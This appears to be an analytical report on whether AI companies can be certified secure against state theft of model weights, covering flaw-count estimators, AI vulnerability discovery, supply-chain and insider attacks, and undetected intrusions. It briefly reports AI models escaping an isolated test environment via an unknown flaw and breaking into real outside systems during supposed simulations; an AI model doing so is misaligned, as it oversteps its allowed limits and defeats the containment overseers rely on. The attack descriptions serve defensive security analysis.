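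| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by team A | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Found by team B | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Found by both | 30 | 0.16 | 30.16 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 400 | 131 |

The formula is accurate for each kind of flaw separately but badly wrong when applied to both together. The teams have found 96 different flaws, so the assessor would report that about 35 remain, when 404 do. Sorting the flaws by difficulty beforehand would correct the estimate, but the assessor can't sort flaws that nobody has found.

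The error has a general form. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that team A and team B find a given flaw. The estimate comes out near

*N* × (average of *p* × average of *q*) / (average of *pq*).

If the two chances are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is right. If the same flaws are hard for both teams to find, the average of *pq* is larger than the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, when the teams are good at finding different flaws. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing and manual review often turn up different flaws, so two teams that split the work this way would find few of the same ones and might overestimate how many the program has. An assessor who sees only the two lists can't tell how far the two errors cancel.

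AI models could serve as the two teams, since they are cheap to run repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the files in which other AI systems had found flaws, and counted how many they found again. Spreading a fixed number of scans over different models worked better than giving them all to one, because the models' blind spots "only partially overlap". Two different models would therefore give a better estimate than two runs of the same one. But even a partial overlap biases the estimate downwards, and a state with other methods could find the flaws that both models miss and keep them secret.

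The estimators that engineers use in automated testing have a similar weakness. A program called a fuzzer feeds the software millions of varied inputs and records how the software behaves on each. Engineers can then estimate the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour, using a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking. The chance is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If ten million inputs produced twenty such behaviours, the chance is about two in a million. This estimate holds only for inputs that the fuzzer itself would generate. If a flaw appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, a fuzzer guessing at random a million times a second would need more than half a million years on average to find it, while an attacker who reads the code might see the value at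 once.

A related formula from ecology, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of species that nobody has seen yet. The minimum is the square of the number of species seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If people had reported 90 valid flaws in a program like Samba, 60 of them once and 30 twice, in line with Bagnall's third, the minimum would be 60² / (2 × 30) = 60 unreported flaws. So many flaws can remain unreported even when the rate of duplicates is high, and when everybody uses the same tools, the number remaining is probably larger than the minimum.

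All of these methods can give an assessor a reason to refuse a certificate, because a high estimate is bad news even if it is an underestimate, but they give much weaker grounds for granting one.

### Discovery by machine

AI systems began finding real zero-days on a small scale. Meserole (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026) told the US Congress that in 2024 an AI agent in a government competition found and fixed one flaw in SQLite, a common database program. In spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley used AI models to find 15 zero-days, and by that summer Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20. Meserole, who runs an association of large AI companies, argued that the models of 2026 had continued this trend.

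The numbers from 2026 are nonetheless far larger. In May, one month into its Glasswing project, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 free software projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws by May. Most of these seem to be real. Of the 1,752 that the model rated as serious and people then checked, 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as rated.

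Fixing flaws is much slower. In May, Coopersmith (2026) copied figures from Anthropic's public dashboard to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table compares them with the figures Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
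| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled while the backlog tripled. Maintainers released a little over three patches a day on average between the two dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped. The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had just removed many findings that duplicated its other findings, so the figures slightly understate the growth in reports. The reports came from a pool of 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed only 6,376.

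In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This is encouraging for an AI company's own programs, but less so for the free software they depend on, which the company often can't repair alone.

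### Draining the stock or refilling it

Anthropic expects the discoveries to make software far safer in the end, once developers can catch flaws before they release a program. This is reasonable, because if the number of old flaws is finite and defenders remove thousands of them, some of those will be in a state's stock. Defenders also have early access to the best AI models, which they lacked in 2016, and software makers can use these models to search the complete source code of their own products. An assessor in 2030 might be able to vouch for a browser or an operating system with more confidence than anyone could today.

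The same numbers can also support a gloomier view. Most of the software had passed earlier reviews, some of it many times, and the people who relied on those reviews were more confident than they should have been. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Programmers also keep adding code that contains new flaws. Fixes can fail too, and *SoK* cites a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A fix can even help attackers, because AI models make it easier to work out an exploit from the patch, as Bagnall notes, and attackers can then use that exploit on everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

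A simple model can help separate the two readings. Suppose programmers add *g* exploitable flaws a year, and defenders remove a fraction *f* of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws settles at *g*/*f*, where additions equal removals. If AI doubles *f* and nothing else changes, that number eventually halves. If AI also doubles the amount of new code, and the new code is no better than the old, the number stays the same, although the average flaw still lasts only half as long. A state would then have to spend money replacing its exploits twice as often, but it would have as many flaws to choose from at any time as before.

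Even a real decline in the number of flaws might not be enough for a certificate, because a thief doesn't need many. Suppose that a state has an average of *m* usable routes into a company's systems, each relying on zero-days, and that the routes come and go independently. The chance that it has at least one at a given moment is 1 − e^(−*m*). With an average of ten routes, that is practically certain. If defenders eliminate nine tenths of them, the chance is still 63 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would require eliminating about 99 percent of the routes. The calculation understates defenders' chances in one respect, because a route into a well-designed system needs several flaws in a row, and closing any one of them breaks it. Layers of defence may therefore matter more to a certificate than the number of flaws in each layer.

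*SoK* calls it an open question whether finding flaws eventually depletes them, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. According to CyberScoop (2026), the security firm VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026 attackers were equally likely to exploit flaws discovered by AI and other newly published flaws. This is mildly reassuring about the flaws AI found, but it can't show how many it missed.

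The most direct test would be to repeat Ablon and Bogart's study. If other people found and disclosed 30 percent of the flaws in a private collection in 2027, instead of about 6 percent, the supply of undisclosed flaws would be shrinking, including the ones that matter for top-tier attackers. The study would be hard to repeat because only governments and exploit sellers have such collections. The RAND researchers asked several sources for data and got it from one.

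Software makers could run a different test that doesn't require anyone's secrets. They could keep one old version of a program unchanged and have each new generation of models from different companies search it. If every generation finds fewer serious flaws than the last, despite being more capable, the old version is running out of them. If each new model sets off another rapid rise in discoveries, as happened with Firefox, the earlier estimates of how many flaws remained were too low, and the current one probably is too.

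They could also publish when the faulty code behind each flaw was written and how long it took for most users to install the fix. If nearly all the serious flaws discovered in 2028 were in code less than a year old, few older flaws would remain that current methods can find, and an assessor could concentrate on recent changes. If the models are still finding serious flaws from 2010, an assessor should assume that a patient state found some of them first.

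## Routes through suppliers and insiders

Even if software had no flaws left to exploit, a state could bribe an engineer at an AI company or tamper with a product before the company bought it. Neither method depends on a mistake in the company's own systems. An assessor could therefore examine all of those systems, correctly find nothing wrong, and certify a company that a state could still steal from.

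### Where the examination stops

Every security assessment has a limited scope. Auditors who write SOC 2 reports, a common type of American security audit, may use the carve-out method, in which they name the cloud provider or other supplier that a company relies on but don't test that supplier's controls. A reader can ask for the supplier's own report, but that report may carve out further suppliers. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and the auditors disclose what they leave out, but an attacker can start from any supplier that they didn't test.

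A company can also leave something out of a risk report without realising that it matters. Anthropic's report of February 2026 omitted the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, although about 50,000 people had access to those platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company admitted in August that it had not considered them "as a risk surface".

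Even physically isolated networks can end up communicating with other systems. Under the SL5 benchmark, stored weights are kept on a completely isolated network, as many government secrets are. One expert told RAND that automated tests of such classified networks recorded about 300 unintended communications a year. Attackers can also provoke a connection. For example, they might disrupt an important service, expecting the staff who rush to repair it to plug a debugging device into the isolated system.

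RAND collected 38 ways of stealing weights, which fall into nine categories. The table shows how much RAND's experts agreed about whether attackers could carry them out.

| Category | Attack vectors | Experts' views on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Fairly close |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | Fairly close |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Fairly close |
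| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Fairly close |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Most agreed that the uncertainty is large |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Very varied |
| Physical access | 7 | Very varied |
| Supply chain | 3 | Very varied |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted recruits | 5 | Very varied |

Suppliers, physical access and human recruitment account for 15 of the 38 attack vectors, as many as the four categories of ordinary hacking. Some vectors are far broader than others, so the count doesn't measure danger. "Services and equipment the organization uses" is a single vector, but it includes everything from AI chips to the electric wiring in the walls.

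Across all the categories, the experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. They therefore disagreed most about what the most capable states can do through suppliers, buildings and people, which is much of what a certificate of resistance would have to cover. RAND notes that academics rarely study these methods and that fewer attackers use them. Its published scores don't show this disagreement, because a middling score could mean that everyone thought an attack moderately feasible, or that half thought it easy and half impossible. Only two of the 32 people interviewed took part as specialists in insider threats.

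The experts did agree that insiders are a serious risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, consulted 20 experts about protecting the research ideas behind AI models, and they also ranked human recruitment as the greatest threat. That result applies only partly to model weights, because a researcher can memorize an idea but not a file of several terabytes. An insider who can't take the file might still help someone else get in.

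### Two poisoned products

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019 hackers broke into the company, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a small program on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product, rather than changing the stored source code, where a programmer might have noticed. Whenever the server began to build Orion, this program swapped in a file containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the compromised software with its digital signature and, from March 2020, sent it to customers as a routine update. About 18,000 of them installed it. The hackers went on to exploit the backdoor at roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which all supply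 many AI developers, among the companies affected.

Customers had mostly assessed their own systems. An agency could show that it had bought Orion from an approved vendor, that every update carried a valid signature, and that its staff installed updates promptly. All of this could be true of an agency that installed the compromised version, and installing it promptly meant getting the backdoor sooner. Few agencies looked further up the supply chain. In December 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 14 of 23 civilian agencies had adopted none of seven basic practices for managing risks from technology suppliers, and that no agency had adopted all seven. The practices include senior oversight and reviews of potential suppliers, and even an agency that followed them might well have missed the backdoor.

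To find the malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion update before a victim did, an assessor would have had to watch the company's build server at work, or rebuild Orion from clean source code and compare the result with the product on sale. Either check required access to SolarWinds, which the agencies' assessors had no right to inspect. One of the victims, the security firm FireEye, discovered the attack after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and the employee said it wasn't theirs. By then the update had been circulating for more than eight months.

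The supplier in the other case was the volunteer project behind xz, a free compression tool that nearly every Linux system includes. One programmer had maintained it for years. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions. One released in February 2024 contained a backdoor into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

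Investigators know of no break-ins through this backdoor, because it had reached only trial editions of Debian, Fedora and a few other Linux distributions. But it had passed the usual checks for such software. The people who assemble those distributions had accepted it, and scanners for known flaws had not flagged it. In 2023 Jia Tan had also persuaded Google, which offers free automated testing to important open-source projects, to switch off one feature when testing xz, probably in preparation. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, discovered the backdoor five weeks after its release, after noticing that logins on his test machine took half a second longer than he expected.

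The xz backdoor would have been even harder for an assessor to catch than the one in SolarWinds's Orion software. The hostile code was hidden in files that looked like the damaged archives a compression tool uses for testing. The instruction that activated it appeared in the packaged release but not in the public source code, and such differences are so common that few people check them. Attacking a server from outside would not have revealed the backdoor, because it responded only to someone with a secret key. At the fourth of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Comparing builds could have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds but not the xz backdoor, because everyone who built the packaged release would have got the same compromised program.

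### A chain with no last link

An assessor who wanted to rule out both kinds of attack would have to examine the suppliers' suppliers, and it is hard to say where to stop. An AI company buys servers containing firmware that another company wrote using a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can contain a backdoor even though its source code is clean. Such a compiler adds a secret password when it compiles the login program, and it copies the whole backdoor into any new compiler it compiles. Trusting today's compiler therefore means trusting the one that built it, and so on back to the first. Programmers have since found that a second compiler can expose the backdoor, provided that nobody has tampered with both. The assessor would also have to examine the software that engineers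 use to design chips, the factories that make them, and everyone who works there.

Attackers also get in through suppliers outside the computer industry. Hackers entered the network of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning system and took the financial details of 110 million customers. RAND also cites press reports that the Stuxnet operation attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Iranian plant.

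Confidence in a supply chain falls quickly as the chain grows. An assessor who was 99.9 percent sure of each of 1,000 independent components would be only 37 percent sure of all of them. In practice, assessors stop when the contract, the budget or a supplier's patience runs out. That is good enough for most customers, but an OC5 operation can spend years on a target and start one link beyond where the assessor stopped.

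### Who can be bought, and who was planted

Whoever used the name Jia Tan was both an insider and a supplier. They joined the xz project rather than breaking into it, and spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust.

According to RAND, recruiting existing employees is easier than most people imagine, because recruiters needn't say whom they work for. They can adapt the story to the employee. They might tell someone who thinks the company too secretive that a small leak would serve openness, or tell someone who fears fast progress in AI that a leak would slow it down. A recruiter can also ask for a trivial favour, such as copying one harmless file, and later threaten to report the employee for it.

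A company can rehearse some insider attacks. Testers could offer employees money under a pretext and count how many report the offer, or apply for jobs with invented histories to see whether background checks catch them. But an employee who turns down $5,000 from a stranger might not turn down a friend of three years who shares the employee's politics. Coercion is even harder to rehearse, because threatening an employee's family would be a crime and cause real fear, even as an exercise. Testers also can't easily imitate a planted recruit whom a state trained years before it chose the target. They can start with an employee's ordinary access and see how far it gets them, but this only shows what a disloyal employee could do, not whether the company has one.

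The other option is to examine the people themselves. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked out what would happen if an employer gave lie-detector tests to 10,000 people, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent person 90 percent of the time, though it thought real screening was almost certainly less accurate. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be for someone to fail, and the council calculated the results for two such thresholds.

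| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |

At the first setting, the employer has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and it misses two others. At the second, it has to investigate only 41 people but misses eight of the ten spies. These results are poor mainly because spies are rare. The first setting catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails only 16 percent of the innocent, but there are 999 innocent people for every spy. Giving a second, independent test of the same quality to the 1,606 who failed would reduce the number of innocent suspects to about 256, but it would also clear one or two of the eight spies.

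For a certificate, the people who pass matter more than the people who fail. Before the test, one person in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass at the first setting, about one in 4,200 is. An employer might reasonably pay for that improvement, but a state may need only one spy in the right job. If each of the ten spies has an independent 80 percent chance of failing at the first setting, the chance of catching them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At the second setting, it is about one in ten million.

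The council's example also specifies how many spies there are, which no real employer knows. Without that number, an assessor can't calculate how likely it is that a person who passed is honest. States also choose and prepare their agents, so their spies may be unusually good at passing the test. Ana Montes, who RAND says spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, passed a polygraph during that time. Background checks and software that monitors behaviour may be more accurate than a polygraph, but they too have to find a handful of people among thousands.

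### Contractors and applicants

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were misusing its models, according to The Next Web's account of the August risk report. A few workers at vendors that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to access models their work didn't involve, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. Mythos Preview was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or enter the company's core networks.

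Ninety minutes is a fast response, but that time is counted from when the tip arrived. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the people on these platforms. Anthropic found that many vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-level threat actor, and that before April such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. This amounts to an admission that a planted recruit would at least have reached the models through the platforms.

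Press reports from the same month describe a similar incident, possibly the same one. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of an online forum accessed Mythos Preview with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up, helped them work out where to find the model. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, adds that they gained access on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited-release programme. If this account is right, the route ran through two outside companies, and an assessor who examined only one of them could easily have missed it.

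Neither account suggests that a state was involved, but states do seem to be trying. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they joined. The article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees.

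Anthropic's prospectus described false job applications that had already happened, although prospectuses also list risks that are only hypothetical. Some false applicants only want a salary, as in the well-documented schemes of North Korean IT workers. The evidence is much better on attempts than on successes, because companies mostly know about the false applicants they caught.

### Limiting what one person can do

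Many security engineers would argue that nobody needs to measure trustworthiness. A bank doesn't have to prove that every cashier is honest if no cashier can open the vault alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely heavily on this idea. They concede that planted operatives are hard to detect, and recommend dividing a company's secrets into sealed compartments so that one operative can reach only one. They also recommend requiring two people for access to the most sensitive material and making holidays compulsory, since a replacement may notice something odd. They propose buying equipment for different compartments through separate channels, because a state may have compromised some suppliers but not all.

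Weights are harder to divide than research ideas, because the machines that run a model need all of them. But a company can encrypt the stored file and split the key into, say, five parts, any three of which can unlock it. One dishonest keyholder then can't decrypt the file alone, and an assessor can verify this without knowing whether the keyholders are honest.

The SolarWinds affair is good evidence that such limits can work. The backdoor had to contact the hackers' servers for instructions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2021 that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised it, and that it had seen this happen at some organisations. Those organisations were safe from this backdoor even though they had misjudged their supplier. Anthropic's contractors are a mixed example, because a flaw let them reach models they weren't supposed to use but did not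 give them the weights.

The reply therefore works against one dishonest person or one bad supplier, as long as the limit covers every copy of the weights and nobody can switch it off alone. It is weaker against two people who cooperate. Suppose 50 employees can approve access to the weights, and a state has recruited two of them. If the requester can choose the approver, the two can approve anything. If the system instead picks one of the other 49 at random after the request is final, a dishonest request will go to an honest colleague 48 times out of 49. But if the requester learns the approver's name before the request is final, the requester can make ordinary requests until the accomplice's name comes up, then change that request. At one request a week, there is an even chance that the name will come up within eight months. An assessor can check how and when the system assigns approvers,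 but not whether two of the 50 employees are accomplices.

The second person doesn't have to know about the theft. US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets, and said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. People often do small favours like this for colleagues. Managers are also a risk because they can grant exceptions to the rules. RAND's list includes attacks in which an investor gains leverage over a company and uses it to get access, and attacks in which executives knowingly cooperate.

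A shared supplier can defeat a division of duties even when every employee is honest. For decades, dozens of governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. The owners could read the messages however carefully those governments divided duties among their clerks. Five keyholders likewise give little protection if they all keep their parts of the key on the same model of security device and its maker has built in a backdoor. A supplier's innocent mistake can spread just as widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. One partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

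Buying through separate channels helps only if the channels share no supplier at any stage. Two procurement teams that order AI chips from different dealers may well receive chips made in the same factory. In March 2024, a company running test versions of Debian and Fedora in separate compartments would have appeared to have two independent suppliers, but both would have delivered the backdoor in xz. A complete inventory of the company's software would have listed xz twice, but not Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the backdoor.

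## Thefts that leave no trace

A company that trusted the wrong supplier or hired the wrong engineer may never find out that its model weights were stolen. Unlike the theft of a painting, copying weights leaves the original in place, and the model keeps answering customers. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two of the RAND researchers, describes how advanced attackers can enter, copy the weights and leave without altering the file, so the theft can go unnoticed.

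Some thieves reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or selling what they took. A state that steals a model for its own use has good reason to keep quiet, because a victim that learned of the theft would try to find and close the route the state used, and the state may want to use that route again to steal the next model. A company that knows of no thefts may therefore have missed one.

### What a quiet year is worth

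Let *p* be the chance that somebody steals the weights during a year. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the company notices a theft within the year if one happens. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a company with a quiet year has lost its weights anyway:

P(theft | no alarm) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The numerator is the probability of a theft that goes unnoticed, and the denominator is the probability of noticing no theft, whether or not one happened. Suppose 100 companies each have a 20 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a year and a 30 percent chance of noticing if that happens. On average, 20 are robbed and six of those notice. Of the 94 companies that notice nothing, 14 have been robbed, so a year without alarms lowers the estimated chance of theft only from 20 to about 15 percent. If companies notice 90 percent of thefts, only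 two of the 82 that notice nothing have been robbed, or 2.4 percent.

| Detection probability | Chance of a theft, after one quiet year | Chance of at least one theft, after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 19% | 66% |
| 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 50% | 11% | 45% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes the same independent risk every year. At a detection probability of 30 percent, a company has more likely than not lost its weights after five quiet years, though most people would find five such years more reassuring than one. This is because each year brings a new chance of theft, and detecting nothing rules out only a small part of that chance. An assessor who doesn't know *p* can also infer from a long silence that thefts are rare, but that inference is just as weak when *d* is low.

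In the formula, a dismissed alert counts the same as no alert. Monitoring software produces many alerts about harmless events, so *d* has to include the chance that a tired analyst takes the one about a real theft seriously.

### Estimating detection from the cases that were detected

Everything now depends on *d*, the fraction of thefts that are noticed. Nobody can count the thefts that everyone missed, so the total is unknown. This matters a great deal for top-tier attackers, but it may not matter much for clumsy criminals, since most of them are eventually discovered.

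Suppose ordinary criminals carry out 900 intrusions and top-tier attackers carry out 100. Defenders notice 80 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, so their records contain 720 ordinary cases and five top-tier ones. Anyone who studies the records will think top-tier attackers account for less than 1 percent of intrusions, when the true share is 10 percent. The five cases will probably also be the least careful of the hundred, so a company that tests its monitoring against them will overestimate how well it detects top-tier attackers.

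RAND warned in 2024 that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how common advanced attack methods are. It said that most advanced hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check what the experts said, but it would be odd if the public record were complete.

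The best-known figures on detected intrusions come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of its investigations during 2025. Intruders had been inside victims' networks for a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of all cases, up from 43 percent.

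The 52 percent is the share of discovered intrusions that victims found themselves, not the probability that an intrusion is detected. The median duration also leaves out intrusions that are still going on, so the longest stays are missing until they end. RAND's researchers could count zero-days that were still secret because the exploit developers had given them a list, but Mandiant's investigators have no such list of ongoing intrusions. Many companies also delete logs after 90 days, which Kutscher says can hide both how an intruder got in and how far the intrusion went.

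The figures also depend on who calls the investigators. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median to the number of long-lasting cases it handled in 2025. A different mix of clients could lower the median again even if no defender improved. Mandiant's 122 days and RAND's "years" could both be right, because Mandiant's figure covers all the espionage it investigated, however skilled the spies, while RAND's claim concerns the advanced groups. Neither gives an assessor a value of *d* for OC5.

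An assessor might respond by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20 percent chance of theft and thinks it equally likely that a company's monitoring catches 90 percent of such thefts or only 5 percent. After a year with no detected theft, the assessor should put the chance that one occurred at about 12 percent. The assessor should also become slightly less confident in the monitoring, raising the chance that it is the poor kind from 50 to 55 percent, because poor monitoring is more likely to produce a year with no detections.

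### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint warning with the NSA and the FBI, reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

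The group did little that a monitoring system would flag. It logged in with valid accounts, worked mainly with the administrative tools already on the machines, and deleted selected log entries. It also studied the victims' logs to learn how employees normally behaved, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. In one network, it probably copied the database of users' password data from three servers over four years.

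In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described how the group hides its approach. It connects to each target through a chain of hacked routers and other devices, uses the chain once and discards it. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hackers often stay for only a few hours or minutes and erase their tracks before the victim notices anything. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) puts the average session at about four hours and the time to build a new chain at less than two minutes. These stays were short because the hackers had finished, not because the defenders noticed quickly, as a short stay would normally suggest.

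The researchers notified hundreds of victims over three years. Their lead, Michael Horka, told Kapko that nobody should read the observations as "a complete census" of the group's activity.

This case offers defenders some reassurance, because a careful state group was caught and the authorities now know a good deal about its methods. But the group attacked hundreds of organisations, and each additional victim gave investigators another chance to spot the pattern. An OC5 operation against one AI company might give them only one chance. The size of the weights helps defenders more. Weights take up terabytes, so RAND expects copying them to be easier to notice than the theft of a few documents or passwords, and limits on outgoing data add to this advantage.

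### The Microsoft signing key

The best-documented theft of a digital secret from a large technology company involved a much smaller file, a signing key. This is a secret number that a service uses to sign the digital passes, called tokens, that let people into their accounts, so anyone who has the key can make valid tokens. In May 2023 a group with ties to the Chinese government began reading other people's email with tokens signed by a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

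According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to Beijing. The board, which the US government set up to investigate major incidents, called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

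The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, on 15 June, about a month after the first known break-in. Its analysts had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The rule needed a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that somebody was making tokens with its key. Anthropic likewise learned from an outsider that contractors were misusing its models.

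Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves had got the key, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the most likely explanation was that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, and that the group had found it during an earlier break-in in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. No log showed the key being taken. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained it, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys as well. btw.media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* still describes how the group got the key as unknown in the public record.

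If the 2021 break-in was the source, the thieves had the key for nearly two years before anyone knew. The theft was discovered only because they used the key. A stolen key is useful only on the victim's systems, where using it can leave a record for somebody like the State Department's analysts to find. Stolen weights run on the thief's own computers, so using them may leave no record at the company. Microsoft could also cancel the key once it knew of the theft, which a company can't do with stolen weights.

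### Making a theft easier to see

The simplest improvement is to stop intruders from quietly rewriting the logs. CISA advises organisations to store logs in a central system, away from the machines they describe. Engineers can also make any change visible by linking the entries with a hash, a short mathematical fingerprint that changes completely when its input changes. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

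*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Altering entry 500 changes fingerprint 500 and every later one, so an outsider who has kept a recent fingerprint can detect the tampering. An assessor can test this easily, but the test shows only whether the record has stayed intact since the system wrote it. A top-tier attacker can work on equipment that records very little. Kutscher describes espionage groups that choose routers and similar devices partly because the usual monitoring software doesn't cover them. An attacker with a valid account can also leave every log entry in place, since the entries will look like an employee's ordinary work. Logs that go back 90 days, however well protected, would cover less than a quarter of a 400-day intrusion and would miss the beginning.

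Decoys are fake files, accounts or passwords that no employee has a reason to touch. Anyone who opens one is probably an intruder, so decoys cause far fewer false alarms than rules about unusual behaviour. They measure how often an intruder unfamiliar with the system picks the wrong thing. A thief who finds ten identical-looking weight files, nine of them fake, has a 90 percent chance of choosing a decoy first. But a thief who has an accomplice inside, or who has watched long enough to know which file the company uses, can go straight to it. Volt Typhoon's patient study of its victims suggests that the best state groups would take the time to find out.

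Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has tested decoys with 121 organisations. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results so far but warns that decoys could create a false sense of security. Outcomes were also hard to measure in the trials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports some evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a target uses decoys, although 90 percent of organisations prefer not to disclose that they use them. Decoys may therefore be worth having as a deterrent. For certification, though, an untouched decoy is another case in which no attack was detected, and the same formula applies.

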